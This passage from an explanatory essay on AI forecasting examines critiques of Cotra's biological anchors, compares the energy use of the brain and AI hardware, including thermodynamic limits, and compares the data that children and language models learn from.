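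For worms, simulating the environment could easily take more computation than simulating the nervous systems. Sempere's example of a simple world is the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 50 million times what Cotra allows for each worm. If every worm needed its own world of that complexity, the total for evolution would rise from 10^41 to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. If trillions of worms could share one, the world would add a negligible amount. Sempere also mentions a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Matching the computation in the worms' nervous systems would take more than 100 million of these. That many could simulate a planet in a lot of detail, but a weather model doesn't represent anything as small as a worm's patch of soil.

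Nobody knows how detailed the world would have to be, so the size of the error is also unknown. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with Sempere, said that an extra 10% would be within the model's precision, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster. Sempere recommends only a small shift towards later dates for most readers.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation the environment would require, but made little progress and turned to energy. Ege Erdil had earlier converted the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the Landauer limit. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and of the whole body, which gives 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They regard both figures, which are a little below Cotra's,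 as conservative upper limits.

The agreement between the estimates should reassure us only a little. If all the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 600 million years had powered computation at the brain's efficiency, the total would be around 10^47 FLOP. The estimates are more than a million times lower, so they presumably count only a tiny share of that energy, and they depend on how large that share is. The method also can't answer Sempere's objection that a simulation has to compute the physics of an animal's surroundings, which real animals don't have to do.

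### Do the errors cancel?

In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Alexander plays down such problems because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The LessWrong critic answers that averaging removes error only when several methods estimate the same quantity and make independent mistakes, though it can also work when the forecaster doesn't know which of several sensible possibilities is true. If the process that generated the possibilities produced some absurd ones, the critic argues, the rest deserve suspicion too.

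The cancelling results from weights that Cotra chose by judgment. The three anchors below the medium-horizon network have a combined weight of 35%, and so do the two anchors above it together with the chance that no anchor is enough. The median of the whole distribution therefore falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor.

Suppose the evolution anchor belongs at 10^48 instead of 10^41. The median hardly moves, because the anchor was already far above it. But the chance of transformative AI this century falls, because most of the 10% probability on that anchor moves beyond the computation available by 2100. A reader who only wants the median can therefore mostly ignore the error, though the median's stability is no evidence that the evolution estimate was accurate. The error still matters to anyone who relies on the late end of the forecast, as Karnofsky does for 2100.

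The three network anchors and the genome anchor, which together have 75% of the weight, all use the same estimate of the brain's speed and the same formula for training data. A mistake in either input shifts all four in the same direction.

### Birds and planes

In aviation, a biological quantity did predict roughly when a technology would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines an argument in the late 1800s between two people forecasting powered flight. One expects it soon after engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. The other replies that nobody understands how birds steer or soar for hours without flapping, and that evolution took an enormous number of generations to produce them. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures for historical engines and found that the first planes flew at about the time engines matched muscle. The planes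 used far more energy than birds do, but power for weight was the quantity that mattered, and engineers could leave efficiency for later.

Kokotajlo thinks many arguments against early AI resemble the second forecaster's: the brain has some impressive property, AI lacks it, and evolution took a long time to produce it, so human-level AI must be far off. He replies that evolution would have made brains intricate and efficient even if a simple network ten times the size could do the same job. A brain that large would use ten times the energy and make birth harder. A longer childhood would make an animal more likely to be eaten before it could reproduce. Engineers don't face these limits, so a critic has to show that AI needs the property and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

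Extra power can make up for poor understanding. People could have flown in very crude machines if engines had been a hundred times as powerful for their weight, although such an engine wouldn't have made Leonardo da Vinci's design work. Kokotajlo expects the same of AI. A bad design may fail at any size, but a good one becomes easier to find as networks grow and train for longer.

He calls the analogy weak evidence and would like to see other inventions with an obvious natural counterpart examined in the same way. His engine data are incomplete. For many steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, which makes the engines look weaker than they were.

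The larger difficulty is knowing which quantity to match. In aviation, physics determines it, because the engine has to lift itself. For AI, Kokotajlo proposes network size and training time, both deliberately left loosely defined. If the test is training compute, the largest runs passed the figure for a human lifetime in about 2021, and five years later nobody has built transformative AI. He had suggested that the details might take a few years. If the test is size, AI has not reached the milestone, because leading models still have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. The bird comparison shows that Yudkowsky was wrong to say that this kind of forecast never works. It also supports his deeper point, since a forecaster who compared birds and machines on energy efficiency would have predicted flight much later than it came.

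### Has the method changed?

Yudkowsky expected AI researchers to find a method that needed less computation long before 2050. Alexander took this to mean a shift too large to count as faster progress with the old methods, just as nobody could have built a plane in 1900 simply by spending more. He sees no such shift up to February 2026. He sees a smaller change around 2024, when reasoning models began to use extra computation at run time and task time horizons started to rise faster. He judges this change too small to explain Cotra's error, and notes that it affected something she wasn't measuring.

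The LessWrong critic thinks this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The critic estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Run-time reasoning compensated for much of the smaller increase, and Cotra's formula has no term for it. A commenter defended Cotra, arguing that reasoning gave the field about two years of progress almost free, but that the gain can't continue for long because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

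Alexander probably underrates the change. Judging by their index scores, OpenAI's models gained more from reasoning and the reinforcement learning behind it than from all the improvement in pretraining between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Whether this vindicates Yudkowsky depends on which of his predictions one tests. He expected the first AGI to use computation so differently that Cotra's parameters and training examples might not apply to it, and he suggested that an important part of it might not be a neural network. Reasoning models don't fit that description, because they are neural networks trained by gradient descent and start from ordinary pretraining. Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm would take over before 2040, given how long deep learning had supplied most of the breakthroughs, and so far he has been right.

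Yudkowsky also wrote that a much smaller advance, an improvement within deep learning that more than halved the computation needed over two years, would be enough to undo Cotra's calculation. His example was mixture of experts, which he didn't expect to succeed but which developers now use widely. Algorithms that improve threefold a year cut the computation needed ninefold in two years, so this prediction came true even without counting reasoning models.

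Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that the calculation was worthless. Crox's recalculation shows that Cotra's framework could account for faster progress once somebody had measured it. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of her error, and Alexander credits him with the reasoning behind it, which was that either deep learning would succeed before 2050 or researchers would look for something better and find it. But he declined to name a year and would say only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050, so nobody can check his timing the way they can check Cotra's.

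Yudkowsky did offer one way to use the anchors, though he called it a clever argument for people who insist on the mistake. A civilisation that knows nothing about minds might need as much computation as evolution used to produce one. As it learns, the requirement falls towards that of a single brain, and Yudkowsky reckoned that gradient descent had already reduced it by a factor of about 10^10. Progress since then is consistent with his argument. If the medium-horizon network needed 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the methods of 2020, a threefold efficiency gain every year brings that down to about 4 × 10^31 with the methods of 2026. At Cotra's assumed rate, it would have fallen only fivefold. Even 4 × 10^31 FLOP is 40 million times the computation in a human lifetime, and neither anchor shows how much of that gap researchers have to close before a transformative model works.

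## What does the brain's 20-watt energy budget show about AI?

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from the brain's 20-watt power consumption, although Yudkowsky chose it as an example of a quantity that nobody would use to forecast AGI. Some infer that AI wastes too much energy for developers to scale it up much further. Others infer that AI could run on a small fraction of the electricity it uses today. Still others argue that the brain is already close to the limits of physics, so machines will have little room to improve once they match it.

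### Where the power goes

To send a signal, a neuron lets charged atoms flow through its membrane, then has to pump them back. The pumps run on ATP, a molecule that cells make using glucose and oxygen. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated how rodent grey matter, where neurons make most of their connections, divides its signalling energy. Spikes use about 47%, the currents that arriving signals set off at synapses use 34%, keeping neurons at their resting voltage uses 13%, and recycling the chemical messenger glutamate uses 3%. Quanta Magazine's figure of at least half for keeping neurons ready to fire seems to contradict this breakdown. Part of the difference probably comes from how the energy is classified, since the pumps that work after a spike also restore the resting voltage, and their work can be counted in either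 category.

Attwell and Laughlin also estimated that if every neuron in the cortex fired once more per second, 100 grams of grey matter would use another 145 millilitres of oxygen an hour. That comes to about 0.8 watts, while 100 grams of human brain uses about 1.4 watts in total. The estimate is based on rodent neurons, which differ from human ones, but an energy demand of this size helps explain why neurons fire so rarely.

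*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) reports that computation in the human cortex takes only 0.1 watts, while sending signals over long distances takes 3.5 watts. Computer chips have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A fair comparison therefore has to include communication energy for both the brain and the chip. Dividing the brain's computation by 0.1 watts instead of its full 20 watts, while dividing a chip's by its whole power draw, would exaggerate the brain's advantage by a factor of 200.

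### Thirty years of learning

Running a brain until its owner is 30 takes:

20 watts × 263,000 hours ≈ 5.3 megawatt-hours (MWh)

That is about six months of electricity for an average American home, based on the household figure in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*. The calculation is simplified in that it treats the brain's power use as constant. Quanta Magazine reports that an infant's brain uses nearly half of the body's energy.

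Companies seldom publish the energy used in training, so the figures for AI models are outside estimates of uneven quality:

| Learner | Energy | Multiple of the brain's 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 5.3 MWh | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 1,300 MWh | 250 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | over 50,000 MWh | over 9,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 310,000 MWh | 59,000 |

The GPT-3 figure comes from an unsigned Dataku blog post, *AI energy consumption data*. The GPT-4 figure appears in *How much energy does AI actually consume?* (Clark, 2025), an article in the Energy Institute's magazine that introduces it with the word "apparently".

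Epoch AI explains its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in more detail, starting with 246 million hours of work by H100 chips at up to 700 watts each. It roughly doubles this for other computing equipment, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and multiplies the result by three quarters because the chips rarely draw full power. The number of chip-hours comes from xAI's vague public statements.

The figures for GPT-3 and Grok 4 are at least consistent with each other. Suppose Grok 4 took 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the largest runs of 2025. Its training then used 1,500 times as much computation as GPT-3's but only about 240 times as much energy. Computation per joule would have improved about sixfold in five years, or 45% a year, close to the roughly 40% a year that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for AI hardware.

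All these estimates cover only the final training run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, the final run takes less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development. Producing a model therefore probably takes more than four times the energy listed in the table. The models' skills also don't match an adult's. GPT-3 was far less capable than an adult, while Grok 4 knows more facts than any person but can't do most people's jobs.

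### Computation per joule

The gap in learning energy between AI models and brains may arise because models need more computation to learn, because chips use more energy per operation, or both. Working out how much each factor contributes requires knowing how much the brain computes.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which is 10^15 FLOP/s divided by 700 watts. The table gives the same calculation for the brain at Carlsmith's central estimate and at both ends of his range. The last two columns split the 59,000-fold energy gap between training Grok 4 and running a brain for 30 years into two factors, again assuming 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

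| Assumed brain rate (FLOP/s) | Brain's FLOP per joule | Compared with an H100 | Grok 4's extra computation | Grok 4's extra energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | a third as much | 45,000 times | 1.3 times |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 35 times as much | 450 times | 130 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 times as much | 4.5 times | 13,000 times |

If the lowest estimate of the brain's computation is right, chips are already about as efficient as neurons, and nearly the whole energy gap comes from how models learn. If the highest estimate is right, models learn with only a few times more computation than people do, and nearly the whole gap comes from hardware. Both estimates fit the same energy figures, so the figures can't show which is right.

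Several smaller choices also change the result. The H100 dates from 2022, and with efficiency improving by 40% a year, the best chips of 2026 should be nearly four times as efficient. That cuts the central estimate of the brain's advantage from 35 times to about 9. Counting the rest of the data centre multiplies the energy per chip by about 2.4, but then one should arguably also count the body that feeds and cools the brain, which multiplies the brain's energy by five. Ho and colleagues expect the ideal energy per operation to rise with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation could take a sixteenth of the energy of the 16-bit ones in the H100 figure. If the brain's operations need only 4-bit precision, comparing them with 16-bit arithmetic overstates the brain's advantage.

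### Is the brain near the physical limit?

The Landauer limit on erasing a bit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Twenty watts could therefore power up to 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, which is the basis for Carlsmith's ceiling of about 10^22. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, seven million times the minimum for erasing a bit. But an operation usually erases several bits. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an essay on LessWrong, allows 16 erasures for multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and on that basis the brain still uses about 400,000 times the minimum.

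In *Brain efficiency*, Jacob Cannell thinks the practical minimum is far higher than Landauer's. A switch that used only the Landauer energy would give the wrong result about half the time, and a reliable one needs about 50 times as much. Brains and chips also consist mostly of wiring, and Cannell calculates that moving a bit one nanometre along an ordinary wire takes about as much energy as one operation of a reliable switch. Over the total length of the brain's wiring, at about ten bits a second, this comes to roughly 1 watt. Synapses also need energy, because they represent numbers by amounts of charge. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers, which adds between 0.1 and 1 watt across the brain. He takes the brain's actual consumption to be about 10 watts, so he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its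 size.

Cannell attributes part of this efficiency to the brain storing its synaptic weights where it uses them. A graphics chip has to fetch a model's weights from separate memory. He calculates that moving the weights of a brain-sized network three centimetres takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

This matters for forecasts of what happens after AI reaches human level. Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell reasons that if engineers could achieve all of that improvement, hardware could keep improving for about two decades after matching the brain, and AI might make those improvements happen much faster. If the brain is near the limit, chips that match its efficiency will have little room left to improve, and progress will be slower from then on. Cannell thinks existing chips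 already compute fast enough for human-level AI, so he isn't arguing that it is far away.

The LessWrong essay objects that none of Cannell's three energy requirements follows from thermodynamics. A machine can recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, even a very reliable one, and must lose only Landauer's minimum when it erases the bit. It can multiply digitally instead of by amounts of charge. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than sending the signal requires. David Wolpert makes a similar point about the complicated machinery that carries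 one bit along a nerve fibre, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), though he notes that some other processes in cells are very efficient. Levy and Calvert put the gap between real and ideal neural computation at a factor of 10^8.

Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of every bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so each time. Few researchers work on reversible computers, which recover that energy, and Cannell doubts they will be practical soon. His qualification resolves much of the disagreement, because the brain is very far from Landauer's limit but may still be close to what conventional engineering can achieve.

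Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency limit for conventional chips directly, from the minimum energy a transistor needs to switch, the number of transistors that must switch for each operation, and the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. This is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it reaches a sixth of the 16-bit limit, which supports Cannell. If it performs 10^17, it exceeds that limit 17-fold, which is possible because the estimate leaves out analogue circuits and memory built into the processor, and the brain has something like both.

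The limit is too distant to affect most current forecasts. If chips improve 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement would take until about 2038, 16 years after the H100's release. Thermodynamics also puts no such cap on algorithms, which have recently improved about threefold a year.

Cannell's argument also doesn't rule out companies building more chips. When a commenter on the LessWrong essay made this point soon after GPT-4's release, Cannell answered that Nvidia made fewer than a million top-end chips a year and would need time to make ten times as many. *AI energy use* reports that AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by the end of 2025, enough to run some 17 million H100s with all their supporting equipment. Cannell's argument is a reason to be cautious about forecasting sudden gains in energy efficiency, but AI can improve very quickly without them.

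### The energy of one answer

When a person and a model complete the same task with the same result, one can compare the energy each used without converting neurons into FLOP.

In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) collects three estimates of the energy used for an ordinary chatbot answer: 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) from OpenAI, 0.24 from Google and about 0.3 from Epoch AI. That is about as much as a brain uses in a minute (0.33 Wh) or a whole body uses in 12 seconds. The model is clearly more efficient at this task if a person needs ten minutes to write something equally good, because in that time the brain uses 3.3 Wh and the body about 17. Even a 30-watt laptop would use 5 Wh in those ten minutes.

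People are more energy-efficient than chatbots at quick perception. Recognising a friend in a photograph takes the brain about a second and 0.006 Wh. A chatbot that used its typical 0.3 Wh on the same photograph would need about 50 times as much energy.

Arithmetic accounts for little of the energy a chatbot uses. Ostrovsky estimates that one response takes about 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 at its best efficiency could do with 0.02 Wh, but that the response uses 0.6 Wh in total. That total includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Some of the rest goes to cooling, and chips also draw power while they wait for data from memory.

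Agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, use much more energy. Dataku gives roughly 50 Wh for a task in which the model uses outside tools 20 times, though this figure is no better supported than its figure for GPT-3. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, relays one heavy user's estimate that a day of work with the coding agent Claude Code uses as much energy as 4,400 typical queries. At 0.3 Wh each, that is 1.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about one run of a dishwasher. In an eight-hour day, a programmer's brain uses 0.16 kWh and the whole body about 0.8 kWh. The agents are therefore more energy-efficient than people if they do more than eight programmers' work in a day, counting only the brain's energy, or more than about two programmers' work, counting the whole body's. A heavy user who runs several agents at once could plausibly get more than two programmers' work from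 them, and perhaps more than eight.

### Altman's comparison with raising a person

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this comparison on 20 February 2026 at an Indian Express event in New Delhi. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, quotes him as saying "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Altman cited 20 years of life and food, then the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought a fair test would compare the energy a trained person and a trained model each use to answer a question, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports criticism from industry leaders and environmental campaigners.

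Altman is probably right about the energy needed to answer an ordinary written question. But his own figure of 0.34 Wh dates from June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, and longer reasoning or agent work can use far more.

The comparison of training energy depends on what one includes. A body that runs on 100 watts uses 17.5 MWh in 20 years, so Grok 4's final training run took as much energy as about 18,000 people get from food by age 20. Growing and transporting that food takes more energy than the food contains. Americans also use energy to heat homes, drive and make the goods they buy. By the national figures Epoch AI uses, the total is about 81 MWh per person each year, or 1,600 MWh over 20 years, so Grok 4's run used about as much energy as 190 upbringings. Counting 30 years of brain energy for each of Altman's 100 billion ancestors adds up to more than a million times the energy of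 Grok 4's training. But language models learn from what people have written, so they depend on the same history, and the comparison should count it for both humans and models or for neither.

A better argument for Altman's view is that developers can copy a model, which spreads its training energy across many users. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If that many people used a model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4, each user's share would be 0.31 kWh. Including research and development would raise it to more than 1.2 kWh, which could still be less than the energy in a day's food. The energy used to raise a person can't be spread this way, because nobody can copy a person.

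However, for that 1.2 kWh each user gets a small part of the model's working time rather than a trained adult, and developers replace leading models far more often than people change careers. A more basic problem is that people would grow up and eat whether or not anyone trained a model, so the electricity for AI adds to the energy people already use. Altman's comparison can show that a machine does a task efficiently, but it doesn't address concerns about total electricity use or emissions.

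### Can developers afford the gap?

Late in 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI can't make up for inefficient learning by scaling. Bouchard cited a calculation by Toby Ord, the philosopher who also questioned OpenAI's loss curve. Scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would, on this calculation, take five times the electricity the world generates in a year, and a million data centres. (In Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord relates the high cost to how little a model can learn from each long attempt.)

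The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and five times that is about half a million times Grok 4's estimated training energy. No company could buy that much electricity, and Bouchard is right that this kind of scaling can't continue unless the methods or chips improve.

However, neither chip efficiency nor algorithmic efficiency is fixed. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year and algorithms three times, the effective computation per joule, measured by what today's algorithms would need for the same result, grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would increase half-a-million-fold in about nine years without any extra electricity. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning improves as fast as training in general, so nine years may be too optimistic. But a calculation that assumes constant efficiency can't support a forecast into the 2030s.

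The models of 2026 are more direct evidence against Bouchard's conclusion. Most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At Grok 4's estimated efficiency, training each of them would have taken under 70,000 MWh, less than a quarter of the energy used to train Grok 4. AI kept improving without a matching increase in the energy used for final training runs, although companies used more energy for experiments and for running their models.

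Electricity is also a small part of the cost. At the $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh that Epoch AI assumes, the electricity for training Grok 4 cost $25 million to $62 million of the roughly $490 million total. Ho and colleagues find a similar share for an H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips became as efficient as brains, a training run at the same hardware prices would be only 5% to 13% cheaper. In the discussion of *Brain efficiency*, a commenter similarly objected to Cannell that $2,000 a year to power a human-level AI would be trivial compared with its value.

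For these reasons, developers have been willing to use far more power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and if chips also do 40% more computation per watt, doubling the power gives 2.8 times as much computation.

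Ostrovsky expects that a leading training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can generate. One site wouldn't have to supply all that power, because a developer can spread a run over several sites, as Epoch AI says Google DeepMind has already done. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas plants that would supply data centres directly, about six times the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025.

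The opposite forecast treats the brain as proof that large energy savings are possible. Some of these savings are already happening, but developers use them for larger models and more users, so total consumption rises and the savings are visible only when ability is held constant. Training GPT-3 took about 1,300 MWh in 2020. If the energy needed for the same result has fallen 4.2-fold a year, reaching GPT-3's level in 2026 takes about 0.2 MWh. With the slower algorithmic progress that Patel and Han measured on small models, it takes about 4 MWh. Both are less than the 5.3 MWh a brain uses in 30 years, although GPT-3 could do only a small part of what a 30-year-old can. These savings didn't require a machine that works like a brain. They also don't show how long the same savings would take for an AI with all of a person's abilities, since nobody has trained one yet.

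Politics may restrict AI's power supply sooner than physics or cost. At least 21 large American data centre projects fell through between July and early November 2026, compared with 23 in all of 2025, according to Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026). The article considers an extreme case in which every American project that hasn't started construction is frozen. The country's data centre capacity would then stop growing in about 2028, at two to two and a half times its present level. Effective compute would grow about 6 times a year, down from 12 to 15, if chip efficiency doubles every year. If efficiency rises by 40% a year, Epoch AI's figure, effective compute would grow about 4.2 times a year, still faster than the 3.6 times that Cotra and Davidson expected with spending on computing still rising.

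## How much less data do people learn from than AI systems?

Developers can buy more chips and build more power plants, but the supply of existing human-written text is fixed. Leading models train on far more text than anyone could read. The size of the data gap between models and people depends on what is counted. Measured in words, a model trains on up to a million times as much data as an adult has taken in. By some counts of visual input, however, a child has taken in more data than the model.

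### Counting words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates upper and lower bounds on how much language people experience. For the upper bound, a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, and reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year. For the lower bound, a child who hears little language gets about 100,000 words a month. Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood, which assumes 2,000 words an hour, is near the middle of Frank's range for adults.

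Meta trained its 2025 model Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, or 30 trillion words. The table compares this with Frank's figures.

| Learner | Words | Llama 4 Scout's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 who hears little language | 6 million | 5,000,000 |
| Adult of 20 who heard little and reads little | 30 million | 1,000,000 |
| Adult of 20 from a talkative home | 200 million | 150,000 |
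| The same adult, reading heavily | 400 million | 75,000 |

In 2023, Frank compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla and found that the models had learned from 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language. The gap has grown since then because developers have kept adding training text.

The amount of language a child hears doesn't seem to matter very much. Frank points out that even a child who hears relatively little can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Children can do this despite a tenfold difference in how many words they hear, so the ability can't depend closely on the number of words.

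The ratios in the table also compare learners with different skills. Llama 4 Scout has learned facts, languages and programming techniques that no single person knows, and it used some of its 30 trillion words to learn them. A fair test would measure how much text a model needs to match one person. Frank adds that even the skills are difficult to compare, because researchers usually give models hard reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help.

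### Counting what a child sees

Children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put a number on this in 2024, in an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^7 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

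A language model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text, yet the child has received nearly 60 times as many bytes through the eyes. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

The rate of 20 megabytes a second is much too high. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres in total, so each fibre would have to carry 80 bits a second. Live Science describes measurements on guinea pigs in which 100,000 ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, sent about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so it should send roughly 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits a second per fibre. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a similar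 rate in awake mice, with a median of 7.5 bits a second per cell.

LeCun has since lowered his figure. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as using about one megabyte a second, which gives 6 × 10^13 bytes by age four, and he rounds this up to 10^14. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he also puts all the text on the internet at 10^14 bytes, so the child's total is now equal to the text's instead of nearly 60 times larger.

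By age 12, a child has been awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so suppose the second adds only 20% to what the first one sends:

1.2 × 10^7 bits per second × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

A token is about four characters long, and each character carries about one bit of information, because the letters around it make it easy to guess. Forty trillion tokens therefore hold about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, and the 12-year-old's eyes have sent 15 times as much. If we instead count the 16 bits a computer uses to store each token, the ratio falls to about four.

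Fifteen is probably too high, because the calculation counts each second of a scene as new data even though little changes from one second to the next. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* defends such comparisons by pointing out that internet text is repetitive too, but the figure of one bit per character already accounts for some of that repetition.

The choice of where to measure matters far more than any of these adjustments:

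| Where one measures | Bits per second | Total by age 12, compared with 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Colour receptors of one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 2,000 times as much |
| Output of both retinas, from the guinea pig measurements | 1.2 × 10^7 | 15 times as much |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 10^6 | about the same |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | an 80th |
| What a person does with it | 10 | an 80,000th |

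The first rate comes from *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, and the lower estimate for the retina and the figure for the cortex come from *The restless brain*. The last rate comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which reviews measurements of how fast people perceive, decide and act. In Twenty Questions, for example, a good player can identify one of about a million things from 20 yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits of information. The other player thinks of the thing in a few seconds, and so chooses it at a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

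A child receives more data than an AI model if we count the signal at the eye, but less if we count the signal further into the brain. Neither choice is obviously wrong. The signal at the retina resembles a model's training data, which is what its developers feed in, but the brain discards nearly all of that signal and can't learn much from the discarded part.

### People who cannot see or hear

People born blind test LeCun's argument better than any calculation does. Vision supplies most sensory data. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum post that counts signals at the receptors, estimates that by age 30 a person has taken in 153 petabytes of visual data, about 5 of touch and less than 0.2 of sound. Commenters objected that the optic nerve passes on 100 to 1,000 times less data than the receptors collect, and thought the touch estimate needed a similar reduction.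 The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but a person born deafblind still misses most of the usual data.

Patel observes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that losing a sense affects skills that depend on it but leaves general intelligence intact. If the volume of sensory data explained why people need so few words, blind people would be less intelligent than sighted people, and deafblind people less intelligent still. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He cites no studies for these claims, but the broad point about intelligence is not in serious dispute.

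This is strong evidence against the idea that visual data explains the gap in words. Still, a child who can't see handles objects, moves around and deals with other people, and a modest amount of such experience might teach things that are hard to learn from text. Many leading models now also train on images and video, so a comparison that counts children's visual data should count the models' visual data too.

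Patel estimates that a person's total sensory input by adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At four bits per token, the retinal estimate for a 12-year-old is 600 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. Researchers have no agreed way to convert visual input into tokens, so precise ratios between human and AI data aren't very reliable.

### A hundred million words for both

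Researchers can also train a model on as few words as a child hears and test what it learns. The BabyLM challenge has done this every year since 2023, with teams training models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023), the limits reflect an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child hears 26 to 91 million words by age 13. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 round would keep both limits and add a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

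*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 32 models of the previous round. The rules let a model train on the same 100 million words up to ten times. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates the grammatical sentence in a pair as more likely, some of the models did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. On GLUE, a set of reading and inference tasks, they did worse than both Llama and people. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, they scored within a few points of the 50% expected from guessing.

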